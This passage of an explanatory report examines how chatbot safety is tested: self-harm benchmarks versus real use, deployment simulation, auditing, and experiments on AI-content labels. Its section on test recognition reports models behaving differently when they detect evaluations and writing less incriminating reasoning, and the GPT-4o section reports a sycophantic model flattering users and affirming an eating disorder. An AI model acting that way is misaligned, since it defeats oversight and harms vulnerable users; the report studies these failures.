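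The margins of error are wide, so it's hard to tell whether the drop on claude.ai from 100% for the previous model, Fable 5, to 94% is real. If the margins are ordinary 95% intervals, the result of 60% (±14) implies a sample of about 50 conversations. A model could pass all 50 and still fail in up to 6% of similar conversations, so a test of this size can detect a serious deterioration but can't show that failures are rare.

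Anthropic's experts also read the transcripts and found a weakness that the score doesn't show. Fable 5.1 tended to acknowledge that self-harm can bring relief, and it sometimes validated a user's fears about seeking help. The replies discouraged self-harm overall, but Anthropic considered these statements undesirable in any context. Before launch, the company partly fixed the problem by adding a line to the claude.ai prompt telling the model not to describe self-harm as effective.

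### Hard cases and ordinary use

Testers choose difficult cases on purpose, because good answers to thousands of easy questions reveal little, so a score of 94% doesn't mean that 6% of suicidal users on claude.ai get a bad reply. OpenAI built its main safety benchmark around conversations that its existing models were handling badly, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. OpenAI included the same warning with its October 2025 results, in which an older model gave acceptable replies in only 27% of hard mental health conversations.

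Choosing cases this way can also make new models look better than they are. If a test consists of an old model's failures, a successor that fails just as often, but in different conversations, will get a better score. Similarly, OpenAI says earlier models did worse on one of its tests of resistance to manipulation, as it expected, because the prompts had been designed to beat those models.

The best evidence on how test scores relate to real behaviour comes from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI. They had access to about 1.3 million real ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the share of unsafe replies on OpenAI's hard self-harm test fell 72%, from 4.7% to 1.3%. In real use, unsafe replies about self-harm fell only 26%, from 5.0 to 3.7 per 100,000 replies on all topics.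 From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the test result got worse while the real rate hardly changed.

The hard tests covered nine kinds of forbidden content across three new releases, and in 16 of the 27 cases they correctly predicted whether the real rate would rise or fall. Guessing would get about half right. Among the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the tests were right in 7. Three of the six misses were on extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the test predicted no change. These tests are still useful for finding faults to fix, but they poorly predict how often users will meet those faults.

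### Forecasts checked against real conversations

Williams and colleagues tried a different approach, which they call deployment simulation. They take recent conversations with the current model, from users who allow this use of their data, and remove identifying details. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and let the new model write the next reply. A grader model counts the bad replies, and this count is the forecast. After release, the same grader counts bad replies in real conversations with the new model to check the forecast.

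OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its simulation got the direction right in 12 of the 13 cases with large changes. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so the simulation might predict 15 bad replies per 100,000 when the actual rate was 10. But for GPT-5.4, the much simpler method of assuming that the new model would behave like the old one gave forecasts that were no worse on average. The simulation was better mainly where behaviour had changed a lot, which is where a developer most needs a warning.

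The simulation underestimated some harms that matter to vulnerable users. It forecast that GPT-5.4 would encourage harmful emotional reliance on the chatbot in 10.6 of every 100,000 replies, slightly below the previous model's actual rate of 12.6. The real rate was 32.1. For replies that reinforce delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs, the forecast was 3.1 per 100,000 and the real rate was 5.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to technical differences between the simulation and the live product, which OpenAI can probably reduce.

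OpenAI doesn't expect the method, at the scale of these experiments, to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A chatbot that sends a billion replies a day could produce nearly 5,000 such failures daily without the simulation detecting them. OpenAI therefore still wants red-teaming and deliberately hard tests alongside the simulation. The forecasts also rely on a grader model to decide which replies are bad, and the study didn't measure whether users came to harm.

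*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) also found that a mental health chatbot, Ash, failed more often on hard tests than in ordinary use. Its failure rate on published tests about suicide and self-harm was between 0.4% and 11.3%. In 20,000 real conversations, the researchers found no case of suicide risk in which Ash failed to offer crisis resources, but they found three cases of self-harm without suicidal intent in which it did.

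The two parts of the study measured different things, so this doesn't show that the tests exaggerated the danger. The 11.3% is the share of direct answers to 30 questions about suicide, some of which were harmless, such as a request for national statistics. The tests also used the model alone, whereas real users had a second system that checked for signs of risk and displayed crisis resources. Psychologists read only conversations that another AI model had flagged, so they couldn't count any risk that this model missed, and Stamatis and colleagues call their failure rate a lower bound. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

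### Long conversations and disagreement among experts

Single messages are easy to test and score, but people in distress often reveal what they mean gradually. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 handled 99.3% of single messages safely but only 60% of whole conversations. The two tests have different grading rules, so part of the gap may come from stricter scoring of conversations. But there also seems to be a real weakness, because reviewers noted that across several topics the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in the same conversation.

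OpenAI now also tests conversations in which no single message gives away the user's intent. Simulated users can reproduce such conversations, but it is much harder to reproduce a relationship that develops over months. Deployment simulation only partly helps, because the old model wrote its side of the real history given to the new model, and the test ends after one new reply. If the new model would have changed the course of the conversation over twenty replies, the simulation won't show it. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several replies in a row and found no meaningful improvement in early experiments. This limit may therefore matter less than it seems, at least for the behaviours they counted.

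Scoring is another weak point, because experts disagree about what a good reply is. Anthropic notes that users' intentions are often ambiguous and that the right response isn't always clear. When clinicians rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI in 2025, they agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. If experts differ on about a quarter of replies, a rise from 92% to 95% may depend on whose judgement the grader model copies. The psychologists who reviewed Ash's conversations agreed much more often, in 97% of cases, but they only had to decide whether a conversation contained a risk and whether crisis resources had appeared. A developer can therefore get consistent scores by asking simple questions, but those scores don't measure whether the rest of the reply was any good.

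People sometimes disagree about whether a safety test result is good because they disagree about medicine. Anthropic counts it as an improvement that its newer model suggests substitutes for self-harm less often. It describes these substitutes as clinically contested, so a clinician who recommends them would presumably consider the same change a decline.

### Models that recognise a test

A test is also a poor guide to behaviour after release if the model behaves better when it detects the test. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, concluded that reliable testing before release had become harder over the previous year. Models more often distinguished tests from real use, and they exploited loopholes in the tests.

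Williams and colleagues tested whether GPT-5.2 can tell safety tests from real use. They showed it records of conversations and tasks and asked whether each was a test. It identified between 98.9% and 100% of the conventional tests, mostly from exam-style questions and similar clues in the format, and mistook only 5.4% of real conversations for tests. It labeled 5.1% of simulated deployments as tests, so it apparently couldn't tell them from real use.

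A model that can recognise a test when asked may not behave differently because of it. In tests of whether a model would scheme against its developers, GPT-5.2's output mentioned unprompted that it was being evaluated in 27% of cases, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. According to a monitoring model, this awareness often influenced what GPT-5.2 did. But the conventional tests in this comparison covered scheming, cheating, coding and mathematics, not users in distress. OpenAI draws many of its consumer safety tests from real conversations, which should be harder to recognise. Tests with invented users are probably easier to recognise, though nobody seems to have measured how much this inflates scores on self-harm.

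Testers mostly discover this kind of behaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. This method may become less reliable. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of testing before release is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI rolled out on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The failure did not involve the model hiding its behaviour. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

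OpenAI traced the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. During training, a model produces many replies, and scores called reward signals determine which kinds become more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favor agreeable replies. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

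Before the launch, the automated tests generally looked good, and the A/B test suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and its research on related problems, such as emotional reliance, wasn't yet part of that process. The company gave the test results more weight than the testers' unease and released the new version.

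Users noticed almost immediately, and VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that ChatGPT was praising virtually any idea and even supporting delusions. When one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about hunger, ChatGPT supplied them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt late that night and on Monday began restoring the old version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

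OpenAI could have foreseen the need for a sycophancy test, because its Model Spec, the company's public statement of how its models should behave, already prohibited sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) he was concerned that the company had released a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones it wanted. The published standard did not protect users in this case because OpenAI had not turned it into a test that could stop a launch.

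The A/B test was misleading because it measured whether users liked the replies, and users like flattery. More users or a longer trial would probably have strengthened the case for launching. The staff who talked to the model came closest to finding the flattery problem, but they had no score to weigh against the favourable ones.

OpenAI then promised several changes to its release process:

- Problems with personality, reliability, deception and invented facts can block a launch, even if the evidence is only a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good.
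- Sycophancy tests become part of the standard checks.
- Some updates go first to volunteers who want to give feedback.
- The company announces even small updates and lists their known limitations. It had not announced this one in advance, because it expected the change to be subtle.

By October 2025, OpenAI had added tests for emotional reliance and mental health to its published results. But emotional reliance was the category in which its simulation predicted only a third of GPT-5.4's actual rate, so testing for a problem does not guarantee an accurate prediction of how often it will occur.

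### When a test changes the product

Tests do lead to safer products. Fable 5.1's new instruction on self-harm is one example, and the previous model provides another. Anthropic reported in its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that the model had become worse in some ways at responding to users who discussed suicide and self-harm, and that changes to the claude.ai prompt had largely fixed this. Without the tests, the company might have learned of the decline from its users, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

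Companies have responded most strongly to the risk of catastrophic misuse. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. OpenAI went further with GPT-6 Astra. After determining that the model might reach OpenAI's highest category of cyberattack capability, it tightened security and paused internal work that didn't meet the new requirements. It also restricted the model's use inside the company for a period before letting more staff use it for coding.

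These companies had decided in advance which results would require action. For self-harm, the published cards give scores but no comparable threshold that a model must meet before it goes on sale. A reader of the Fable 5.1 card can't tell whether a score of 80% on claude.ai would have delayed the launch, though Anthropic's threshold might well be sensible.

### Proposals for outside auditors

Developers currently choose the tests, run them and decide what to publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts check the companies' safety claims with access to confidential information, including training processes, the insides of models and interviews with staff. The audits would cover risks including emotional harms such as addiction to AI and the facilitation of self-harm.

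They define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. This level matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as the minimum for all the most advanced developers. At the second, which they want the leading companies to reach soon, auditors see more confidential material and examine the company as a whole. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The top two levels aren't yet feasible.

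Audit findings would also go out of date, because a company can change a chatbot's model or instructions within days. The proposal therefore combines periodic in-depth reviews with automated monitoring and a new review after each major release or serious incident. This goes well beyond the yearly check of procedures that Illinois will require.

Several of the authors work for organisations that assess AI systems and could gain from a larger market for audits. Their argument that companies shouldn't assess their own systems is still reasonable, and the GPT-4o episode partly supports it. An outsider with no launch date to meet might have given more weight to the testers' unease. But an auditor who checked only that OpenAI had run its listed tests would have passed the update. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to set their own criteria, and rules to stop companies from seeking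 out lenient auditors. Who should pay the auditors remains unsettled.

Access to data may matter as much as independence. The most predictive tests use recent private conversations, which OpenAI acknowledges outside evaluators generally can't get. Williams and colleagues tried using WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, instead. Forecasts based on it were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models was better about 64% of the time. Outsiders could therefore do useful work with public data, but an auditor with secure access to recent private conversations could do considerably better.

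### Releasing chatbots the way doctors test drugs

Another proposal is to treat the release itself as an experiment. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a list of research priorities drawn up by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, calls for real-world trials of chatbots' effects on mental health, with a cautious, graduated rollout "as in clinical trials". It presents this as a direction for research, not a finished design.

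Drug trials begin with a few closely watched volunteers and expand only if the results are acceptable. In the later stages, researchers assign the new drug at random, so differences between people who get it and people who don't are likely to be due to the drug. The researchers state in advance which outcome they will measure, and an independent committee can stop the trial. A chatbot developer could do the same by giving a new model to a random 1% of consenting adults, tracking their mental health for some months, and giving it to more people only if the first group did no worse than users of the old model.

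Companies already release products in stages, as OpenAI did on a small scale with its A/B test of GPT-4o. That test did not measure health outcomes, was too short for harm to develop, and gave no one outside the company the power to stop the launch. OpenAI's later plan to test with volunteers gives it earlier feedback, but people who sign up to test software may be quite unlike the users most at risk.

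A proper trial would be slow compared with the pace of new releases, and it would have to be very large to detect rare harms. If the new model halved the yearly risk of 20 in 100,000 from the earlier example, researchers would need to follow about 235,000 people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A company with hundreds of millions of users could run a trial that large, but it might replace the model before the results came in. Smaller trials would have to measure something more common, such as symptoms of depression or loneliness.

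## Experiments on labels for AI-made content

Researchers have run many experiments on labels, which can be tested in an online survey of about ten minutes. A trial of a new chatbot's effects on health, by contrast, would take a year and hundreds of thousands of people. The surveys give fairly direct evidence on whether a label changes people's beliefs when they see it, but weaker evidence about what people do next. None of the surveys described here measured financial losses or injuries.

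### How a label experiment works

Researchers recruit people online and show them a post, randomly choosing who sees it with a label. Participants usually rate how much they believe the post's claim, how credible the image or its source seems, and how likely they would be to share, like or comment on it. People may share a post they don't believe because it is funny or shocking.

Studies use different rating scales, so researchers often convert results into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people's answers vary. By convention, an effect of 0.2 SD is small and 0.8 SD is large.

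Labels also differ in whether they describe how content was made or warn that it may deceive. "AI-generated" is a process label, while "misleading" and "false" are harm labels. Labelling laws mostly require process labels, which are easier to apply because nobody has to judge whether the content is true. But content can be true or false whether or not AI was used to make it. A process label therefore helps against misinformation only if people take the use of AI as a sign that content is false, and they will sometimes be wrong.

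### Misleading images

In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of label on 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw one social media post containing an image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as AI-generated and misleading. Participants first said how likely they were to engage with the post, then did an unrelated task to draw their attention away from the label, and finally rated their belief in the post's claim.

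In the first study, from October 2023, a plain "AI-generated" label lowered belief in the claim by 0.14 standard deviations (SD), and a "manipulated" label lowered it by 0.27 SD. If answers follow a bell curve, a 0.14 SD drop puts the typical person who saw the label at about the 44th percentile of the unlabelled group. In the second study, two months later, a label saying that the image was AI-generated and could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34 SD.

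The 0.14 and 0.34 figures come from different experiments with differently worded labels, so they don't show that the warning more than doubled the effect of the AI notice. The averages reported for the second study imply that its plain AI label lowered belief by about 0.23 SD, which would mean adding the warning made the effect about 50% larger.

The plain AI label had little effect on people's stated willingness to share the post, which fell by 0.04 SD in the first study and 0.07 SD in the second. Neither drop is distinguishable from zero, though the margins of error allow for a small real drop. In the first study, the three labels that didn't mention AI reduced willingness to share. Wittenberg and colleagues note that a label with no effect on engagement may be what a platform wants if it only aims to inform users, since most AI content is harmless. The lack of effect is a weakness if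 the aim is to limit misinformation, because people can doubt a picture and still share it.

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan's *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (2026) found larger effects among 877 German Instagram users in April 2025. Participants saw twelve posts, six with real news photographs and six with AI-made or AI-altered images, and judged whether each event had really happened. An "AI-generated" label lowered belief in the event by 0.27 standard deviations, and a "misleading" label lowered it by 0.28. The text under the "misleading" label also mentioned AI, so the two labels differed less than their headings did.

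*Labeling Synthetic Content* (2025) compared ten label designs, which varied in tone, colour, position and detail, in an experiment with 911 people. Labels made participants more likely to think that content was AI-made, but their trust in the label depended on its design.

### Deepfake videos

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested whether deepfake videos still influence people who have been warned that they are fake. The three experiments had 175, 275 and 223 participants. In the first two, people watched a secretly filmed video in which John Carter, a fictional local official, seemed to admit in a bar to taking a bribe. Some participants first read a specific warning that this video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". The warning should, in principle, remove all of the video's influence,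 because a fabricated confession is no evidence of guilt. A control group saw a version in which noise from a slot machine drowned out the confession.

Participants then rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from -3 (definitely not) to 3 (definitely yes), with 0 meaning "impossible to say". In the second experiment, the average was 2.14 among people who saw the deepfake without a warning, 0.62 among those who got the specific warning, and -0.29 in the control group. The control group shows what people thought without hearing the confession, so the deepfake's influence is the distance from that baseline:

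- Without a warning, the influence was 2.14 − (−0.29) = 2.43 points.
- With the specific warning, it was 0.62 − (−0.29) = 0.91 points.
- The warning therefore removed (2.43 − 0.91) / 2.43, or about 63%, of the influence.

These averages come from small groups of 37, 34 and 48 people. The reported test statistics imply that between 0.2 and 1.6 points of influence could plausibly have remained after the warning. Even if the 2.43 were exact, the warning might have removed anywhere from a third to nine-tenths of the influence.

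Even people who believed the warning were sometimes influenced by the video. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who received the warning agreed that the video was a deepfake, but 28 of those 52 (54%) still relied on its content to conclude that Carter was guilty, compared with 12% of the control group. The third experiment used a different kind of deepfake, in which a vegan influencer seemed to confess to eating meat. People who got the warning still leaned towards believing the confession, with an average of 1.04, though this experiment had no control group.

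Clark and Lewandowsky raise another possible explanation. Both the man and the fake he appeared in were invented, and some participants may not have kept these two layers of fiction apart. A film viewer can call a character guilty without believing that the actor committed a crime. The participants' written explanations showed no sign of this confusion, but Clark and Lewandowsky say they can't rule it out. Also, people usually know something about a real politician before they see a video of him, while the participants knew nothing about Carter.

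A later study used larger groups. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, including Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports two experiments with 1,250 British participants each. People read about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake of a witness who named a local politician as the driver. Some viewers were warned that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and that its content was therefore likely to be false. The warning reduced belief in the politician's guilt in both experiments, but people who received it still thought him guiltier than people who never saw the video did.

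In the second experiment, some participants also heard a voiceover describing the witness as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. Together, this description and the warning cut the deepfake's effect by only about half, compared with an unflagged video of a respected doctor. The warning alone must have removed less than half when the witness seemed respectable, so the 63% from the smaller study may be too optimistic. Spearing and colleagues suggest that people dislike leaving an event unexplained, so they keep relying on the only account they have of who was driving when a warning discredits it without offering another. The accident and the politician were also fictional, so the larger samples don't settle the question about layers of fiction.

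### Written arguments and news

Labels seem to have less effect on how people respond to written arguments. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages shifted people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Although 92% of the participants who saw a label believed it, the labels had no significant effect on persuasion, judgements of accuracy or willingness to share.

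A label that leaves an argument just as persuasive hasn't necessarily failed. A reader can weigh an argument for paying student-athletes without knowing who wrote it, whereas a photograph persuades largely because people assume a camera took it. Knowing that AI wrote an argument gives the reader little reason to reject it, unless it relies on facts that the AI may have invented. The result is more worrying for anyone who hopes that labels will weaken large-scale AI propaganda, since readers could notice and believe a label and still find the message just as persuasive.

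*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) surveyed 3,861 British adults chosen at random from the population, a better sample than the volunteer panels that most of these studies use. Participants read an article about a universal basic income on a page resembling the BBC News website. For half of them, the article ended with a statement that ChatGPT had generated it. The label lowered perceived accuracy slightly, by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, and reduced interest in the policy, but didn't change support for it. So the two studies disagree about accuracy but agree that the label didn't change people's opinions of the policy.

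Other research is less consistent. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes one experiment in which people found arguments significantly less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI instead of a human. In another, disclosure made little difference when the AI had tailored the message to the reader's personality. If that second result holds generally, labels would be least useful against propaganda tailored to its readers.

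### Effects on true posts and unlabelled fakes

A label can change how people judge everything else in a feed. Wittenberg and colleagues showed each participant only one misleading, AI-made post, so they couldn't measure this effect. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) asked 1,354 people in the EU and the United States to judge a mix of true and false claims paired with AI-made and human-made images.

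Labels helped participants judge the posts they were meant for, false claims with AI-made images. Participants judged 82.1% of these claims correctly without labels and 84.9% with labels. Some people in the groups with labels saw deliberate labelling errors, so accurate labels would have done slightly better.

But participants also became less willing to believe true claims with AI-made images, and more willing to believe false claims with human-made ones. Overall, participants accepted 28% of false claims whether or not they had seen labels, while the share of true claims they accepted fell from 43% to 41%, so labels made them slightly worse at telling true from false. The experiment used equal numbers of each kind of post, unlike real feeds. Labels would do more good in a feed where most of the misinformation used AI-made images, but could do harm where it relied on older tricks, such as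 a genuine photograph from a different event.

The extra trust in unlabelled posts resembles the implied truth effect, in which people take the absence of a warning to mean that someone has checked the content. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested for this effect by labelling only three of the six AI-made images each participant saw. Belief in unlabelled images rose by 0.057 SD, about a fifth of the size of the label's direct effect. Most of that increase seems to have been for real photographs, where extra trust is a benefit. For unlabelled AI-made images, belief rose by only 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is indistinguishable from zero.

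Even an effect this small could matter if labels are rare. The "AI-generated" label lowered belief by 0.091 in the same units. If both numbers are taken at face value, labels would have to cover about 11% of AI-made images before they reduced average belief in them. Below that, the small increase in belief in the many unlabelled fakes would outweigh the larger decrease for the few labelled ones. The true threshold is probably lower, because people who rarely see labels have less reason to read anything into their absence. The section after next covers how much AI content platforms label, but fakes made by fraudsters and propagandists are surely among the least likely to carry a label. Marking genuine content too might help. Pawelczyk and colleagues point to an earlier fact-checking experiment in which adding "verified" labels to true headlines removed the extra trust in unmarked ones.

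Mistaken and vague warnings also reduce trust in real evidence. Clark and Lewandowsky showed some people a genuine video of Carter's confession, played by an actor. Belief in his guilt averaged 2.18 without a warning and 1.29 when a warning wrongly called the video a deepfake. A politician caught on camera could benefit in the same way by claiming the footage is fake. A general reminder that deepfakes exist lowered belief in the genuine video to 1.49. The general reminder reduced belief in the fake video about as much as the specific warning did, but it didn't make people more likely to recognise the video as fake. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore advise against general warnings.

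In the most troubling result for labelling, from an experiment in China, an AI label made accurate posts less credible and false posts more credible. ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts* reports that Teng Lin and Yiqing Zhang asked 433 people to rate eight posts about food safety and disease, written by ChatGPT in the style of the social network Weibo. Half of the posts were accurate and half were false. Some, chosen at random, carried a red notice that the content "was detected as being generated by AI". The notice lowered the credibility of accurate posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale. The press release, *AI disclosure labels may do more harm than good* (2026), warns that labels may unintentionally amplify misinformation.

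Lin and Zhang suggest that people see machines as objective, which makes false claims that sound factual more credible, but also as cold, which makes careful explanations less credible. They add that Chinese audiences view AI more favourably than Western ones do. These explanations are speculative because the experiment didn't test them. It used only four false posts, and Lin and Zhang had excluded any that early readers found very convincing. Wittenberg and colleagues found the opposite with dozens of misleading images. The Chinese result justifies testing labels on health claims in other countries, but it is weak evidence that labels generally make falsehoods more credible.

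### Why the results differ

| Study | What people saw | Label or warning | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wittenberg and colleagues, first study | Misleading AI images | "AI-generated" | Belief down 0.14 SD |
| Wittenberg and colleagues, second study | Misleading AI images | AI-generated and could mislead | Belief down 0.34 SD |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues | AI images among real photographs | "AI-generated" | Belief down 0.27 SD |
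| Clark and Lewandowsky, second experiment | Deepfake confession | Flagged as a deepfake | About 63% of influence removed |
| Gallegos and colleagues | Policy arguments | Written by an expert AI model | No significant change in persuasion |
| Wang and colleagues | News article on a policy | Generated by ChatGPT | Accuracy rating down 0.163 points; support unchanged |
| Lin and Zhang | True and false health posts | Detected as AI-generated | True posts less credible, false posts more |

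Much of the variation probably comes from what the label implies about the content. If a picture seems to show a famous boxer waving a flag in the ring, learning that AI made it means the event almost certainly didn't happen, whereas learning that AI wrote an article about a basic income reveals almost nothing about whether the article is accurate. Studies of misleading images test labels where they are most informative, so their results shouldn't be applied to text or to accurate AI content.

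People may also read more into a label than it contains. Wittenberg and colleagues cite research in which readers rated news headlines labeled "AI-generated" as less accurate, whether or not the headlines were true, because they assumed AI had invented the whole story. In their own experiments, participants said even the plain AI label helped them judge, at least somewhat, whether a post was true, although it described only how the image was made.

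A label's wording can strengthen or weaken these inferences. Gallegos and colleagues called their AI an "expert" model, which may have offset any distrust. In the experiments on deepfakes, the warnings explained that such videos show people doing or saying things they never did, which is close to calling the content false. Vague labels may be worse than no label. *The paradox of AI content labeling* (Gong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared clear and ambiguous labels in simulated social media feeds and found that the ambiguous ones made people more likely to avoid the content altogether. Meta moved to vaguer wording when it changed its label from "Made with AI" to "AI info" after users complained that it had wrongly flagged their photographs.

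The date of a study matters because familiarity with AI is growing quickly. In Wang and colleagues' mid-2024 survey, about half of respondents had heard little or nothing about generative AI. Explaining the technology before showing the article weakened the label's effect on perceived accuracy, which suggests that labels may have less effect as people become more familiar with AI. The German study found a larger effect in 2025 than the American one had in 2023, but the two also differed in country, images and platform, so comparing them reveals little about the trend.

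The timing of a label may also matter. Clark and Lewandowsky showed their warning before the video, Wittenberg and colleagues put a small banner beneath the image, and the British participants saw the label only after reading the article. The deepfake warnings may look stronger partly because people couldn't miss them, but the studies also differed in content and wording, so comparing them can't show how much timing contributed.

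### From surveys to real feeds

Survey participants have agreed to pay attention, and researchers usually discard the answers of those who don't. Even so, some of Wittenberg and colleagues' participants said they hadn't noticed the label at first. Spearing and colleagues showed their warning alone on the screen for at least five seconds, and they expect the subtler labels on real platforms to work less well. People who scroll through hundreds of posts may see many labels a day and stop noticing them. A survey that shows a few posts once can't measure whether that happens, or whether a change in belief lasts.

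Another weakness is the reliance on stated intentions. A participant who says "I would share this" risks nothing and sends nothing to friends, and may give the answer they think the researchers want. Wittenberg and colleagues expect such answers to be related to real behaviour, but they don't claim that effects on real behaviour would be the same size.

*Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) explains why better evidence is scarce. Researchers can build an imitation feed and record what people click, but participants know they are in a study. On a live platform, outside researchers can use only the tools any user has, such as posts, replies, messages and advertisements. They can't decide who sees a label, and experimenting on people who haven't agreed to take part raises ethical and legal problems. No published study appears to have randomly assigned AI labels to users of a live platform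 and measured what they believed or shared.

*Made with AI* (Carney, Riveros and Tully, 2025) combines an analysis of engagement on TikTok, after the platform introduced rules on disclosing AI content, with a series of experiments. Posts with a disclosure received 7% to 8% fewer likes than comparable posts without one, according to Sherlock Communications' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?*. The TikTok data can't prove that the label caused the drop, because creators who disclose may differ from those who don't, but the experiments also found that disclosure reduces engagement.

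Wittenberg and colleagues, by contrast, found that the AI label barely affected engagement. The results probably differ because people follow TikTok creators and feel they know them. Carney and colleagues found that a disclosure weakens this bond because viewers think the creator made less effort. Worries about manipulation did not explain the 7% to 8% drop in likes, so the drop provides almost no evidence about whether labels protect viewers from misinformation.

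In Copenhagen Business School's *AI labels reduce social media engagement*, Michael Wessel describes experiments in which identical content got less engagement when it was labeled as AI-generated, with a smaller loss when the label said AI had only enhanced it. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) notes that this penalty for honest creators could discourage disclosure. However, Lau's *This Video Was Made by AI* reports on a study in which disclosure increased engagement with short videos but made them seem lower in quality.

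Researchers have also studied warnings about false content in general on live platforms. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite a study of Twitter's warning labels that found no overall effect on how people interacted with posts, although well-explained warnings could reduce interaction. This result is less encouraging than the surveys, in which harm labels usually did better than plain AI labels.

Platforms could answer many of these questions themselves. A company could show a clearer or more prominent AI label to a random 1% of its users, then compare how often they and other users reshared posts that fact-checkers later rated false. It could run this trial even where the law requires some label, because only the wording or size would vary. It could also check whether the users who saw the new label became more likely to share unlabelled fakes, and whether the effect had faded after three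 months.

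## Experiments with people using chatbots

People who open ChatGPT or a companion app usually know that they are talking to a machine, whereas people who see a synthetic picture may not know where it came from. A notice saying so can therefore protect chatbot users only if it changes what they do with that knowledge. Researchers can test this by having people use a chatbot with or without the notice and then measuring their decisions, mood or attachment. Similar experiments can show whether a chatbot that gives good answers in a test also leads its users to good decisions.

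### Reminders that the chatbot is not human

Laws that require repeated reminders assume that users will grow less attached if they remember that the chatbot has no feelings. Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, dispute this in a February 2026 opinion paper, summarised in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. They point to studies showing that users of companion chatbots know they are talking to a machine and become attached anyway. Some people confide in a chatbot because a machine won't judge them or gossip, and confiding makes them feel closer to it. A reminder could therefore strengthen the attachment.

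Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also think reminders could hurt isolated users by telling them that their only source of support isn't a person. They warn that in the most extreme cases, a reminder could encourage someone to think of suicide as a way to join the chatbot. They say one young person who died by suicide expressed this wish in a final message.

Accounts from users support parts of this argument. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes a Reddit user who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one companion over more than a year. The user knew it wasn't human, but felt rejected and grieved when an update made it colder. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a woman who had discussed the possible loss of her boyfriend with a chatbot said that confiding in a machine made her sad, because it seemed to mean she had nobody else.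 So people can become attached to a chatbot they know isn't human, and knowing this can be painful. But neither account compares people who received reminders with people who didn't, so they can't show that reminders make things worse.

The case for keeping reminders also rests on indirect evidence. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), which followed users over time, found that even general-purpose chatbots with few human-like features could produce attachment, trust and dependence. It recommends constantly reminding users that their companion isn't human. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) found that how human the chatbot Replika seemed to people helped explain how much it affected their social lives. Reminders might weaken these effects if they made a chatbot seem less human. However, the trial didn't test reminders, and they may not change how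 human a chatbot seems.

A notice at the start of a conversation is easier to defend than repeated reminders. It takes little of the user's time and helps anyone who is unsure, such as a customer who can't tell whether they have reached a person or a bot. Laestadius's doubts are mainly about users who knowingly seek out a chatbot. She and Campos-Castillo want researchers to work out when reminders should appear and when they should pause, and Michigan State University (2026) adds that the best wording is also unknown. A trial could randomly assign users different wordings and frequencies, then measure attachment and distress.

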